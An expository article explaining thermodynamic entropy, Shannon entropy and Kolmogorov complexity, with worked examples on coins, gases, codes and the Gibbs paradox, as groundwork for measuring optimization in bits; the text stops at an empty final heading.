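# Entropy and the definition of optimization: thermodynamic entropy, Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

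## States, probabilities and bits: what has to be measured

Entropy is the name of several related quantities in physics, information theory and computer science. In statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and pressure by the motion of very many particles, it measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a given large-scale description. In Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, it measures how uncertain a source of messages is. A third quantity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and some writers treat it as a kind of entropy too. Optimization, in the broadest sense, is any process that brings a system from many possible starting states into a few preferred ones. People who study it often describe it as a decrease in entropy and would like to measure it in bits, but whether they can depends on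 which entropy they mean.

### From optimization to entropy

In its broad sense, "optimization" covers much more than engineering or numerical search. The examples in Flint's *The ground of optimization* range from a ball in a valley to a team of people building a house inside a sealed chamber. The ball ends at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts, even if it is pushed along the way. If someone takes down a few walls of the house at night, the builders put them up again in the morning. Billiard balls in motion do not recover like this. If one of them is moved a few inches, they will probably all come to rest somewhere else. Flint's definition therefore requires a set of target states much smaller than the set of starting states, and recovery from disturbances on the way.

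Alex Altair, who leads the research group Dovetail, works in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents, goals and optimization are. In his *Draft introduction to optimization*, he imagines space probes landing all over a planet whose fog hides the ground. The probes then roll far from their landing spots and gather in clusters, because the planet has large craters. This breaks no laws of physics, but an observer who didn't know about the craters would find it odd. Altair describes the system as "pushing against probability" and wants to know how hard it pushes.

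In *Introduction to abstract entropy*, Altair (2022) writes that while researching optimization he decided he had to understand what entropy really is, and found that textbooks and encyclopedias mostly covered its use in their own fields. In a footnote he summarizes the link as "optimization is a decrease in entropy", but adds that this phrase is "hiding innumerable subtleties". One of them is that physics permits the decrease only in part of a larger system, as *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* argues. Dovetail's later *Optimization* avoids the word entropy and describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the space of states. This description is perhaps safer, but it still requires a way to measure the size of a region.

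Before anyone can count bits of optimization, they have to settle what the possible states are and how likely each of them was. Suppose a valley floor is divided into 1,024 equal patches, and a ball that could start on any of them always ends on the same one. Going from 1,024 possibilities to one takes ten halvings, which suggests ten bits of optimization. Dividing the same floor into patches half as large gives 2,048 of them. If the ball still ends on a single patch, the count rises to eleven bits, although neither the valley nor the ball has changed.

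### Microstates and macrostates

The running example is a row of 100 coins on a table. A *microstate* is a complete description of a system at a chosen level of precision. Here it is the list of faces the coins show, from left to right, ignoring their temperature, scratches and angles. Each coin has two faces, so there are 2^100 microstates, or about 1.27 × 10^30.

A *macrostate* is the set of microstates that share the same values of a chosen coarse description. For a row of 100 coins, the usual description is the number of heads. This gives 101 macrostates, from no heads to 100, and they differ greatly in size. Only one row is all heads. A hundred rows have 99 heads, since the single tail can be in any of a hundred places. About 1.01 × 10^29 rows have exactly 50 heads, which is about 8 per cent of all possible rows. For a gas, the coarse description might be volume, temperature and pressure,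 and the microstate would be the position and velocity of every particle.

In principle, as Altair remarks, any subset of the microstates could be a macrostate, but people choose subsets that correspond to something they can observe or care about. For example, a row of 100 coins that starts with heads and strictly alternates has 50 heads, so counting heads puts it in a macrostate with about 10^29 other rows. If we instead count the neighbouring pairs that show different faces, all 99 pairs differ, and the row shares its macrostate with only one other, the alternating row that starts with tails. The size of a row's macrostate therefore depends on what the observer chooses to measure.

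### Bits

Numbers of arrangements like 10^29 are awkward to handle, and they multiply when systems are combined. If a second row of 100 coins is added to the first, every arrangement of one row can occur with every arrangement of the other, so the pair has 2^200 arrangements. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times it must be halved to reach 1, so the logarithm of 8 is 3, that of 2^100 is 100, and that of 2^200 is 200. Each halving of the number of possibilities is one *bit*.

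Altair explains the idea with the children's game Guess Who?, in which each player tries to identify the card that the other has picked by asking yes/no questions. If all the cards are equally likely, the best question eliminates half of those that remain, and the number of questions needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cards. For the coins, a player who knows nothing about the row needs 100 questions, and "Is the first coin heads?" is a perfectly good one to start with. If the player has already learned the number of heads, fewer bits remain:

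| Heads in the row | Rows that fit | Bits left to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 90 | 1.73 × 10^13 | 44.0 |
| 75 | 2.43 × 10^23 | 77.7 |
| 60 | 1.37 × 10^28 | 93.5 |
| 50 | 1.01 × 10^29 | 96.3 |
| not known | 1.27 × 10^30 | 100 |

Learning that the row has exactly 50 heads therefore gives only 3.7 bits of information, while learning that it has 99 heads gives more than 93 bits.

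Most of these figures are not whole numbers, but they make sense as average numbers of yes-or-no questions. For example, twelve positions of a Rubik's Cube are one quarter turn from solved (six faces, two directions), and the base-2 logarithm of 12 is about 3.58. A player can identify one of the twelve with questions arranged so that four positions take three questions each and the other eight take four. The average is 3.67, slightly above the logarithm, and identifying several positions together can bring the average per position closer to it. Physicists usually take logarithms to the base *e* instead, which changes only the unit. One bit is about 0.69 nats, the nat being the natural unit.

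A bit depends on the other ways a state could have been, as Altair argues using the example of balls in a box. If every possible row of coins had heads in first place, the first coin would hold no information, though it would look the same. When half of all possible rows have the first coin heads and half have it tails, it does no harm to think of a bit as stored in the first coin. But a bit need not be in any particular coin. Whether the number of heads is even also splits the 2^100 rows exactly in half, so the answer is worth one bit, yet turning over any one of the hundred coins changes it.

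### The reference distribution

Counting is enough when all microstates are equally likely. Otherwise, one needs a *probability distribution*, which assigns each microstate a number between zero and one, with all the numbers adding up to one. For fair coins, each row has probability 1/2^100. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, the row of 100 heads has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and any particular row with 50 heads has a probability of about 5 in 10^53.

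When some cases are more likely than others, a bit has to measure a halving of the probability rather than of the number of cases. In Guess Who?, if your friend picks the card "Susan" half the time, "Is it Susan?" is an excellent first question, even though a "no" eliminates only one of two dozen cards. A "yes" is worth one bit because it rules out half of the probability.

How improbable an optimizer's result was depends on the *reference distribution*, the set of probabilities, or plain counts, against which one judges the outcome. Suppose somebody leaves all 100 coins on the table showing heads. Against fair coins, that outcome has a probability of 1/2^100, or 100 halvings. Against coins that land heads nine times in ten, the same outcome, produced by the same actions, takes only about 15.2 halvings.

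In Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization*, the person measuring has to choose which alternatives to compare an outcome with. Once an observer knows that there is a crater, a probe at the bottom of it is no surprise. The crater is interesting when compared with all the other landscapes that might have lain under the fog. His second example is a rocket that carries samples from the planet back to Earth. One could treat every position in the space around the two planets as equally likely. One could also spread the probability evenly over only the outcomes in which the fuel releases a certain amount of energy, or consider only the orbits that have this energy and pass through the launch site. Each step uses more knowledge of the rocket and makes its arrival on Earth less surprising.

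In the extreme case, the reference distribution gives probability 1 to whatever happened, and no process counts as optimizing. Altair rejects this choice by pointing out that nobody who sees a coin land heads concludes that the chance of heads was 100 per cent. That seems right, but it leaves a wide range of defensible choices. The claim "this process achieved 100 bits of optimization" is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference distribution, much as a height is incomplete unless we know whether it is measured from sea level or from the street.

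### Three questions about one row

With these terms in place, it is possible to ask three things about the coins that sound alike.

About 1.01 × 10^29 arrangements of 100 coins have exactly 50 heads, and the base-2 logarithm of that count is 96.3 bits. The count is the size of a set, so we can calculate it without tossing any coins, and it is the same whether or not the coins are fair.

The uncertainty of someone who knows only the coins' bias depends on that bias. If the coins always land heads, there is no uncertainty. If they are fair, all 2^100 rows are equally likely and the uncertainty is 100 bits. For a bias in between, we need a rule for averaging over likely and unlikely rows. Any such rule gives a result that depends only on the distribution, not on how the coins have actually fallen.

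*How short a description does this particular row have?* The alternating row can be described as "heads, tails, fifty times over." Most rows have no such pattern, and there is hardly a shorter way to describe them than to list all hundred faces. The length of the shortest description is a property of a single state. It can differ between two rows that both have 50 heads and that fair coins produce with the same probability, so neither the count nor the uncertainty can distinguish them.

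*Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968; first published in 1965) distinguishes a combinatorial approach to measuring information from a probabilistic one, then introduces an algorithmic approach for individual objects. The combinatorial approach takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, and Kolmogorov thought it important that this does not depend logically on any assumption about probabilities. The probabilistic approach seemed natural to him for bulk traffic such as congratulatory telegrams, which consists of many loosely related messages with stable frequencies. He was less sure what it could mean to ask how much information *War and Peace* contains, since a probabilistic answer would require a set of "possible novels" with a probability for each.

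Kolmogorov also reported a figure for Russian of about 1.9 bits per character, obtained by counting all the grammatically correct texts that can be composed from the words of a standard dictionary. In experiments at Moscow State University, people guessed how literary texts would continue, which gave upper estimates between 0.9 and 1.4. The first figure measures what the grammar permits, while the guessing experiments measure what an informed reader still cannot predict. Kolmogorov found such a gap natural because a literary text has to satisfy many requirements besides grammar. He also expected that reasonable ways of defining the measure for single objects might disagree by some hundreds of bits. That difference hardly matters for a novel, but for a row of 100 coins it could be larger than the answer itself, so the coin example is better for illustrating the idea than for measuring complexity.

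Much of the confusion about entropy comes from switching between these questions without saying so, which the word "order" makes easy to do. *Chapter 15 Thermodynamics*, part of an online physics textbook, describes 100 heads as the most orderly outcome for 100 coins and 50 heads with 50 tails as the least orderly. This is correct as a ranking of macrostates by size, but a strictly alternating row also has 50 heads, and most people would call it very orderly. Suppose someone jolts the table and the alternating row turns into a jumble with 53 heads. The entropy based on the number of heads falls slightly, from 96.3 bits to 96.1, because fewer rows have 53 heads than have 50, while the entropy based on the shortest description rises, probably by a good deal. Both results are correct because the first measures the set of rows with the same number of heads and the second measures the particular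 row on the table.

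## Entropy in thermodynamics and statistical mechanics

Counting the rows that have a given number of heads is a small version of how physicists count the microstates of a gas. But physicists measured entropy using only heat and temperature before anyone could count microstates, and the counting later explained their measurements.

### Heat divided by temperature

Rudolf Clausius, the German physicist who coined the word "entropy" in 1865, defined it by how it changes. When a body reversibly absorbs a small amount of heat, its entropy rises by that heat divided by the absolute temperature. Over a longer reversible process, the change is the sum of these fractions, ∫dQ/T. A process is reversible if a tiny change in the conditions would make it run backwards. Applying the definition requires a calorimeter and a thermometer but no theory of atoms.

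Melting a gram of ice at 0 °C, or 273 kelvin, takes about 334 joules of heat, which raises the ice's entropy by 334/273, or 1.22 joules per kelvin (J/K). In a room at 20 °C, the air that supplies the heat is warmer, so its entropy falls by only 334/293, or 1.14 J/K. Total entropy rises by 0.08 J/K and the ice melts. In a freezer at −10 °C, the air's entropy would fall by 1.27 J/K, more than the ice's would rise. The ice stays frozen because, under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

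Suppose a mole of ideal gas, about 6.02 × 10^23 molecules, slowly pushes a piston until its volume doubles, while heat from the surroundings keeps its temperature at 300 kelvin. The gas does about 1,729 joules of work and takes in the same amount of heat, so its entropy rises by 1,729/300, or 5.76 J/K. If the gas instead rushes through an open valve into an empty second container of the same size, no heat flows and the gas does no work, yet its entropy still rises by 5.76 J/K. Entropy depends only on the state a body is in, so one calculates the change along a reversible path between the same two states, even if the gas never took that path.

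One bit of entropy equals 9.57 × 10^-24 J/K (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023, *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*). The gas's 5.76 J/K is therefore 6.02 × 10^23 bits, or one per molecule. The gram of ice contains about 3.3 × 10^22 molecules and gains 1.3 × 10^23 bits when it melts, or 3.8 per molecule. Clausius's definition does not explain why the gas's figure is a whole number of bits per molecule.

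### Boltzmann's volume and Gibbs's average

Ludwig Boltzmann proposed the explanation in 1877. As Dieks (2012) summarizes it, every macrostate occupies a volume in the space of microstates, and the logarithm of this volume gives the entropy Clausius had defined. The formula is S = k log W, where the logarithm is natural and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10^-23 J/K. For coins, W is the number of microstates. For a gas, W is a volume in *phase space*, because positions and velocities vary continuously. Each point in phase space specifies the position and momentum of every particle.

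When the gas doubles its volume at constant temperature, each molecule has twice as much room and the same range of velocities. With N molecules, W grows by a factor of 2^N and the entropy by Nk log 2, which is 5.76 J/K for a mole. The extra bit per molecule specifies which half of the enlarged space the molecule is in. For ice it is easier to start from the entropy, because counting the arrangements of liquid water is very hard, while the entropy of melting can be found with a calorimeter. It is 3.8 bits per molecule, so melting multiplies the number of arrangements by about 14 for every molecule.

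The size of W depends on the unit of volume in phase space, but this unit cancels when one entropy is subtracted from another. An absolute entropy requires a natural unit, which Planck's constant provides. In *What Is Entropy?*, Baez (2024) uses it to explain why hydrogen at room temperature and pressure has an entropy of about 23 bits per molecule. Doubling the hydrogen's volume would raise this to about 24 bits.

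Josiah Willard Gibbs started from a probability distribution over microstates. The Gibbs entropy, −k Σ p log p, is k times the average of −log p over the distribution, where p is the probability of each microstate. For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. Gibbs called the averaged logarithm the average of the "index of probability", according to *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy* (2024). Apart from the constant k, the formula is the same as Shannon's measure of uncertainty.

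The Boltzmann entropy depends on how phase space is divided into macrostates and which one the system is in, while the Gibbs entropy depends on a probability distribution over microstates. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* that a classical gas has a definite microstate but no distribution of its own, so someone has to choose one.

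If the distribution is even over a single macrostate, each of its W microstates has probability 1/W, and Gibbs's formula reduces to k log W. For an isolated system at equilibrium, physicists usually spread the probability over all microstates with roughly the right energy, including those in other macrostates. This barely changes the entropy, because the equilibrium macrostate usually fills more than 99.99 per cent of the volume these microstates occupy. The same would be true of a much smaller share. With 100 coins, the entropy of the macrostate of 50 heads is only 3.7 bits short of the full 100. With 10^23 coins, only about one row in 4 × 10^11 has exactly half heads, but the entropy of that macrostate is just 39 bits short of the full 10^23.

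The physicist Edwin Jaynes completed the link to Clausius in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965). He took the standard distribution for a system at a fixed temperature and showed that its Gibbs entropy changes by exactly ∫dQ/T along a reversible path. He also related Gibbs entropy to volume in phase space. The smallest region that contains the system with 50 per cent probability and the smallest that contains it with 99 per cent differ enormously in volume. In a large system, though, the logarithms of the two volumes are practically the same per particle, and both match the Gibbs entropy per particle.

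Another of Boltzmann's formulas, H, is easy to confuse with these, but it uses only the distribution of single molecules. Jaynes showed that it gives the entropy a fluid would have if its molecules exerted no forces on one another, so its error for a real liquid grows in proportion to the amount of liquid. This criticism does not apply to k log W, which Jaynes derived from Gibbs's formula.

Away from equilibrium, the Boltzmann and Gibbs entropies can differ. Goldstein and colleagues imagine an isolated room with a battery-powered heater that is either on or off, and an observer who assigns each possibility a probability of one half. Ten minutes later the room is either hot, with high entropy, or unchanged, with low entropy. The Gibbs entropy of the observer's distribution is one bit more than the average of these two entropies, which is wrong in either case. The same thing happens if a mechanical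 coin toss sets the switch, so the problem also arises when the probabilities do not express somebody's ignorance.

### How entropy rises under reversible laws

The laws that govern the motion of molecules are reversible, so any motion they allow could also run backwards. By Liouville's theorem, they also preserve volume in phase space, though a region of microstates may stretch into long thin threads over time. The Gibbs entropy of the exact distribution, often called the fine-grained entropy, is therefore constant, even while a gas expands or ice melts. Entropy can grow only in a coarse-grained description, which records the cell of phase space that the system is in but not its exact microstate.

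A toy system shows where the growth comes from. A counter starts on the first of four squares arranged in a ring, next to a row of 100 fair coins. At each step a player looks at the next two coins. If both show heads, the counter moves one square clockwise; if both show tails, one square anticlockwise; if they differ, it stays. The player never turns a coin over. The rule is deterministic and also reversible, since a player walking back along the row could undo every move.

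At the start there are 2^100 possible microstates, one for each row of coins, all equally likely. Each leads to a different microstate, so after every step there are still 2^100 equally likely ones, and the entropy of the whole stays at 100 bits. To someone who watches only the counter, it seems to move at random. It stays where it is with probability 1/2 and moves to each neighbouring square with probability 1/4:

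| Step | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Entropy of the counter (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 5/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 9/32 | 1/4 | 7/32 | 1/4 | 1.99 |

This is a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. It preserves the uniform distribution, because if all four squares have probability 1/4, each passes on as much probability as it receives. From any other starting distribution, the entropy never falls, because each new probability is a weighted average of old ones, and averaging makes them more even. Ebtekar and Hutter prove the general result, which also covers cells of unequal volume. The result holds on average, but entropy can fall in a single run. For example, the probability of being on square 3 after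 two steps is 1/8, or three halvings. If a counter there then moves to square 2, which has a probability of 1/4, the number of halvings drops to two.

The counter's position depends on the coins that the player has read. An observer who ignores this dependence adds 100 bits for the row to nearly 2 for the counter and gets almost 102, although the exact total is still 100. In a gas, collisions similarly create correlations between the positions and velocities of molecules that no pressure gauge can register.

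A rule that sent the counter to square 1 from any of the four squares would reduce the counter's entropy from two bits to zero. An optimizer likewise reduces the entropy of the thing it optimizes. But the rule would merge four microstates into one, which reversible laws do not permit unless something else keeps a record of where the counter was.

The growth of entropy in the table depends on the coarse-grained motion being Markovian, which is true of the counter only while the player reads fresh coins. The row of coins runs out after fifty steps, and if the player then walks back along it, undoing the moves, the counter returns to square 1 and its entropy drops to zero. Ebtekar and Hutter call it an open problem to say when a coarse-graining of a real system is even approximately Markovian. They point to toy systems in which the property holds exactly, and note that much of the field takes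 it for granted.

A similar reversal occurs in the spin-echo experiment that Erwin Hahn published in 1950. A sample with no observable magnetization develops a large magnetization every time, because its atomic magnets still carry the effects of earlier treatment. Jaynes called this a gross violation of any version of the second law that leaves out a system's history.

Jaynes rejected coarse-graining as a proof of the second law. He argued that the growth in entropy comes only from an artificial division into cells, and that the exact and coarse distributions give the same predictions for observable quantities. His own proof uses the conservation of phase-space volume directly. Suppose an experimenter prepares a gas in equilibrium, so that its microstate may lie anywhere in a region of volume W, and then reliably brings it to new values of pressure and temperature without letting heat in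 or out. Every microstate in the original region must end up among those that fit the new values. Since the region keeps its volume, the new macrostate must have a volume of at least W, or the experiment would sometimes fail.

This argument is elegant and needs no Markov chains. But it compares a start in equilibrium with a later state that the experimenter can reproduce, and does not show that entropy rises steadily in between. The Markov assumption gives that stronger result but is hard to justify. Both arguments also assume a low-entropy start. Goldstein and colleagues trace the irreversibility of thermodynamics to very special initial conditions of the universe.

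A fall in entropy is still possible, but a noticeable one is overwhelmingly unlikely. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, considers two macrostates whose entropies differ by one microcalorie divided by room temperature, and puts the ratio of their volumes at *e* to the power 10^16. The exponent seems to be nearer 10^15, but this makes no practical difference.

### Work, and whether anyone wants the result

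Entropy limits how much work a system can yield, which makes it useful to engineers. When a mole of ideal gas slowly doubles its volume against a piston at 300 kelvin, it can do 1,729 joules of work. If it instead rushes through a valve into a vacuum, it does no work, and the work lost equals the temperature multiplied by the 5.76 J/K of new entropy. At 300 kelvin, each bit of new entropy corresponds to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of lost work.

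In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C describes the capacity to do work as "really the same as the capacity to perform optimization". This may be right about the resources an optimizer uses up, but the entropy of the result is a poor guide to whether the result is good. A freezer lowers the entropy of each gram of water it freezes by 1.22 J/K, both when its owner wants ice cubes and when the owner has forgotten a bottle that is about to burst.

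The numbers of bits that matter to people also tend to be tiny on this scale. Suppose that building a house means putting each of 10,000 bricks in its one correct place, out of about a million possible places. That is about 20 bits per brick and 200,000 bits in all, or 1.9 × 10^-18 J/K. Melting one gram of ice increases entropy by more than 10^17 times as much. Measuring only the thermodynamic entropy of the building site would therefore detect the builders' body heat but not the arrangement of the bricks.

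### Jaynes and the choice of variables

The 200,000 bits appear only if we describe the site by the positions of its bricks. Jaynes held that thermodynamic entropy always depends on such a choice of variables. His 1965 example is a crystal of Rochelle salt, which becomes electrically polarized under strain. An experimenter who works with the crystal's temperature and pressure finds a different entropy function from one who works with its temperature, strain and polarization. Asking for "the entropy of the crystal" is therefore meaningless until we specify the variables that define its state.

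He made the case at greater length with the *Gibbs paradox*. A partition separates half a mole of one gas from half a mole of another at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, each gas spreads through twice its former volume, and the entropy rises by 5.76 J/K. The increase is the same however similar the two gases are, but it is zero if they are the same gas. Jaynes found the solution in Gibbs's early work. An entropy change depends on what it would take to restore the original macrostate. Putting the partition back is enough for a single gas, but with two gases someone has to sort the molecules, which leaves changes in the outside world.

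The Gibbs paradox also includes a puzzle about counting. If we treat the molecules of a single gas as labelled, removing the partition gives each molecule twice the volume, so k log W rises by one bit per molecule, although Clausius's entropy does not rise. The usual remedy is to divide W by N!, the number of ways to relabel N molecules. Jaynes argued that Clausius's definition never settled the matter because it compares states with the same number of molecules, so we must add a condition for how entropy varies with that number. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) offers a solution that does not divide by N! and treats the Gibbs entropy as a measure of ignorance.

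Jaynes then imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 dissolves in "Whifnium", an undiscovered element. Today's chemists assign no entropy change to the mixing of argon with argon, and all their predictions are correct. After the discovery, an experimenter can place a movable Whifnium piston next to the partition. A2 passes through the piston and A1 does not, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands. With half a mole of each kind at 300 kelvin, this yields about 865 joules of work. A second piston, made of a material that lets only A1 through, yields another 865. The total work equals the temperature multiplied by the 5.76 J/K entropy change that chemists left out before the discovery.

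If the two kinds of argon diffuse into each other, every atom may follow the same path it would have followed before anyone knew of Whifnium. The two generations of chemists assign different entropy changes to this same process, and both are right. Someone who knows about the pistons can make the second law appear to fail. An observer who has never heard of A1 and A2 sees 1,729 joules of heat leave the surroundings and turn entirely into work, while the argon seems to end up just as it began. Jaynes concludes that the second law should be limited to the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating the chosen variables.

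Critics reply that physical processes don't depend on what anyone knows. Shalizi and Moore (2003) write in *What Is a Macrostate?* that if entropy is ignorance, an ice cube melts "when I become sufficiently ignorant of it". Goldstein and colleagues ask whether heat flowed from cold bodies to hot ones before humans existed. These are good objections to the idea that entropy measures somebody's beliefs, and Jaynes invites them by writing of "human information". They have much less force against the argon example, which depends on what an experimenter can do. A chemist who believed in A1 and A2 but had no pistons could not use that belief to extract work. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, describe thermodynamics as relative to the available resources, but deny that this makes it subjective. They compare it with special relativity, in which an "observer" is only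 a frame of reference.

How much freedom this leaves is less clear. Goldstein and colleagues concede that there is no unique definition of states that look the same, but argue that the arbitrariness matters less as systems get larger. This argument is convincing for the exact boundaries of a macrostate. For 100 coins, counting 49, 50 and 51 heads as one macrostate adds only about 1.6 bits to the entropy of 50 heads. The argument fails for a new variable such as the kind of argon, which changes the entropy by up to a bit per molecule however much gas there is. To choose between sets of variables, Shalizi and Moore suggest adding variables until the description is Markovian, meaning that the variables' present values predict the future as well as their history does. By this standard, net magnetization alone is a poor description of Hahn's sample.

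Once the variables are chosen, though, entropy doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Two people who describe a gram of water by its temperature and pressure will both find with a calorimeter that it gained 1.22 J/K of entropy when it melted, even if one of them expected a different figure. Likewise, anyone who counts the two kinds of argon as different gases must predict a definite amount of work, and can check that prediction with the pistons.

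## Shannon entropy and how it differs from the physical quantity

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, needed a measure of uncertainty for telegrams and telephone calls. Unlike thermodynamic entropy, this uncertainty can't be calculated from measurements of heat. His formula in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* is the one Gibbs used for gases, without the constant k.

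### Surprisal and its average

The *surprisal* of an outcome with probability p is −log2 p, the number of halvings that reduce a probability of 1 to p. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and tails has 3.32 bits. The probabilities of independent tosses multiply, so their surprisals add, and 100 heads in a row has a surprisal of 15.2 bits.

*Shannon entropy*, written H, is the average surprisal under a distribution: H = −Σ p log2 p. One toss of the biased coin has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.469 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin. A hundred tosses have 46.9 bits. All heads is the likeliest of the 2^100 rows, yet its surprisal is less than a third of this average:

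| Heads in the row | Rows that fit | Surprisal of each row (bits) | Chance of this number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 15.2 | 0.003% |
| 95 | 7.5 × 10^7 | 31.1 | 3.4% |
| 90 | 1.73 × 10^13 | 46.9 | 13.2% |
| 85 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 62.7 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1.01 × 10^29 | 173.7 | 5 × 10^-22 % |

Each extra tail makes a row one-ninth as likely and adds 3.17 bits to its surprisal. But far more rows have about ten tails than have none, so the row that comes up nearly always has about ten. Its surprisal is within ten bits of the entropy about three times in four.

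Shannon proved that, when N is large, nearly all the probability falls on sequences whose surprisal per symbol is very close to H. For most purposes one can therefore treat the source as if it produced only 2^(HN) sequences, all equally likely. A million of the biased coins have 2^1,000,000 possible rows, but in effect they produce only about 2^469,000 of them. The most likely single row is not one of these. Jaynes's result about phase space is the same effect in a gas, where regions of very different probability have almost the same logarithm of volume per particle.

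Shannon also derived the formula from three requirements. A measure of uncertainty should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely, and stay the same overall when a choice is split into steps. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.46 bits. One could first toss a fair coin to decide whether the first outcome happens, and choose between the other two only if it doesn't. The toss has an entropy of one bit, and the second choice has 0.92 bits but is needed only half the time, so the total is 1 + ½ × 0.92 = 1.46 bits. Only −K Σ p log p meets all three requirements, where the constant K sets the unit. But Shannon wrote that the theorem and its assumptions "are in no way necessary for the present theory", and expected the definition's consequences to justify it.

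### Codes

The most useful consequence is about the length of messages. A *prefix code* gives each outcome a string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. A receiver who reads 0110 knows that the first codeword is 0 and the second is 110, even with no space between them.

*Kraft's inequality* limits how many short codewords a prefix code can have. If we write an endless string of binary digits by tossing a fair coin, the string starts with a given codeword of length L with probability 2^(−L). It can't start with two different codewords of a prefix code, so these probabilities add up to at most one: Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 1. The code above reaches this limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Conversely, for any lengths that satisfy the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

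A set of codeword lengths therefore works like a set of probabilities, q = 2^(−L). If the outcomes' true probabilities are p, the average message length is Σ p log2(1/q), which exceeds the entropy by Σ p log2(p/q). This excess is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ q − 1, which Kraft's inequality keeps at or below zero. No prefix code can therefore have an average length below the entropy, and a code reaches the entropy only if the length of each outcome's codeword equals its surprisal.

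Surprisals are rarely whole numbers, but rounding each of them up adds less than one binary digit to the average codeword length. That addition is large for a single coin, whose two faces need one digit each although the entropy is only 0.469 bits. If we give the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 to the pairs HH, HT, TH and TT, the average falls to 0.645 digits per coin. The best code for groups of three averages 0.533 digits per coin. A code for the whole row of 100 coins can average between 46.9 and 47.9 digits in total, with a codeword of 16 digits for all heads.

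*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) introduces entropy as the average number of bits a code needs, because this measure, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, is computable and comes with a scheme that can reproduce the data.

### Two distributions, or two variables

If the best code for coins that land heads nine times in ten is used for fair coins, tails turn up half the time and each takes 3.32 bits, so the average length for a row of 100 rises to 173.7 bits, ignoring rounding. This average is the *cross-entropy*, Σ p log2(1/q), the average length of messages that follow a distribution p in a code built for a distribution q. The best code for fair coins would need only 100 bits. The excess of 73.7 bits is the *relative entropy* of p with respect to q, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

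Relative entropy is not symmetric. If the coins are biased and the code treats them as fair, messages take 100 bits instead of 46.9, a waste of 53.1. Shannon used "relative entropy" differently, for the ratio of a source's entropy to the highest entropy possible with the same symbols.

*Mutual information* measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair, H(x) + H(y) − H(x, y). In the game with the counter on four squares, the unread row of coins has 100 bits of entropy and the counter has 1.5 bits after one step. The row determines where the counter is, so the pair also has 100 bits, and the mutual information is 1.5 bits. The first coin alone carries only half a bit about the counter. If it shows heads, the counter has either stayed or moved clockwise, with equal chances, which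 leaves one bit of uncertainty, and tails also leaves one bit.

Shannon showed that learning one variable never increases the uncertainty about another on average, but a particular observation can increase it. For example, someone who is nearly certain that there is no fire becomes much less certain when the smoke alarm goes off. On most nights the alarm is silent, which makes a fire slightly less likely, and these small reductions in uncertainty outweigh the rare large increase in the average.

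### The same formula in physics

The shared name is partly an accident. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) repeats Shannon's later anecdote that he had thought of calling his quantity, H, "information" and then "uncertainty", until the mathematician John von Neumann recommended "entropy". But Shannon also pointed out in his paper that H has the form of entropy in statistical mechanics, with p as the probability that a system is in a given cell of phase space.

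Physical entropy is calculated from the probabilities of a body's microstates, which its energy and temperature determine, while Shannon entropy is calculated from the probabilities of messages, which usually come from counting. If 26 letters and a space were all equally likely, a text would have log2 27, or about 4.75, bits per character. Shannon estimated that the statistical structure of English over stretches of up to about eight letters reduces this by roughly half. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and ask somebody to restore them. The result depends on how much context is taken into account.

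The units also differ, with one bit corresponding to 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin. *Reformulation of Classical Thermodynamics from Information Theory* (2024) proposes measuring entropy in moles of bits instead of joules per kelvin. A gram of ice would then gain 0.21 moles of bits when it melts. This unit is tidier, but one would have to put the conversion factor back to calculate heat or work.

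The information stored in everyday devices is tiny when converted to physical units. A one-terabyte drive stores at most 8 × 10^12 bits, which corresponds to 7.7 × 10^-11 J/K. A hundred grams of aluminium, perhaps the weight of the drive's casing, has an entropy of about 105 J/K at room temperature, more than a trillion times as much. At the 23 bits per molecule that Baez explains for hydrogen, about a trillionth of a gram of the gas would match the whole drive. The stored bits are also physical states, so uncertainty about them contributes to the drive's Gibbs entropy, but far too little for a calorimeter to detect. The data have the maximum entropy only when every possible content is equally likely. They have none relative to someone who knows exactly what is on the drive, although that knowledge leaves the casing's thermodynamic entropy unchanged.

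### One concept or two

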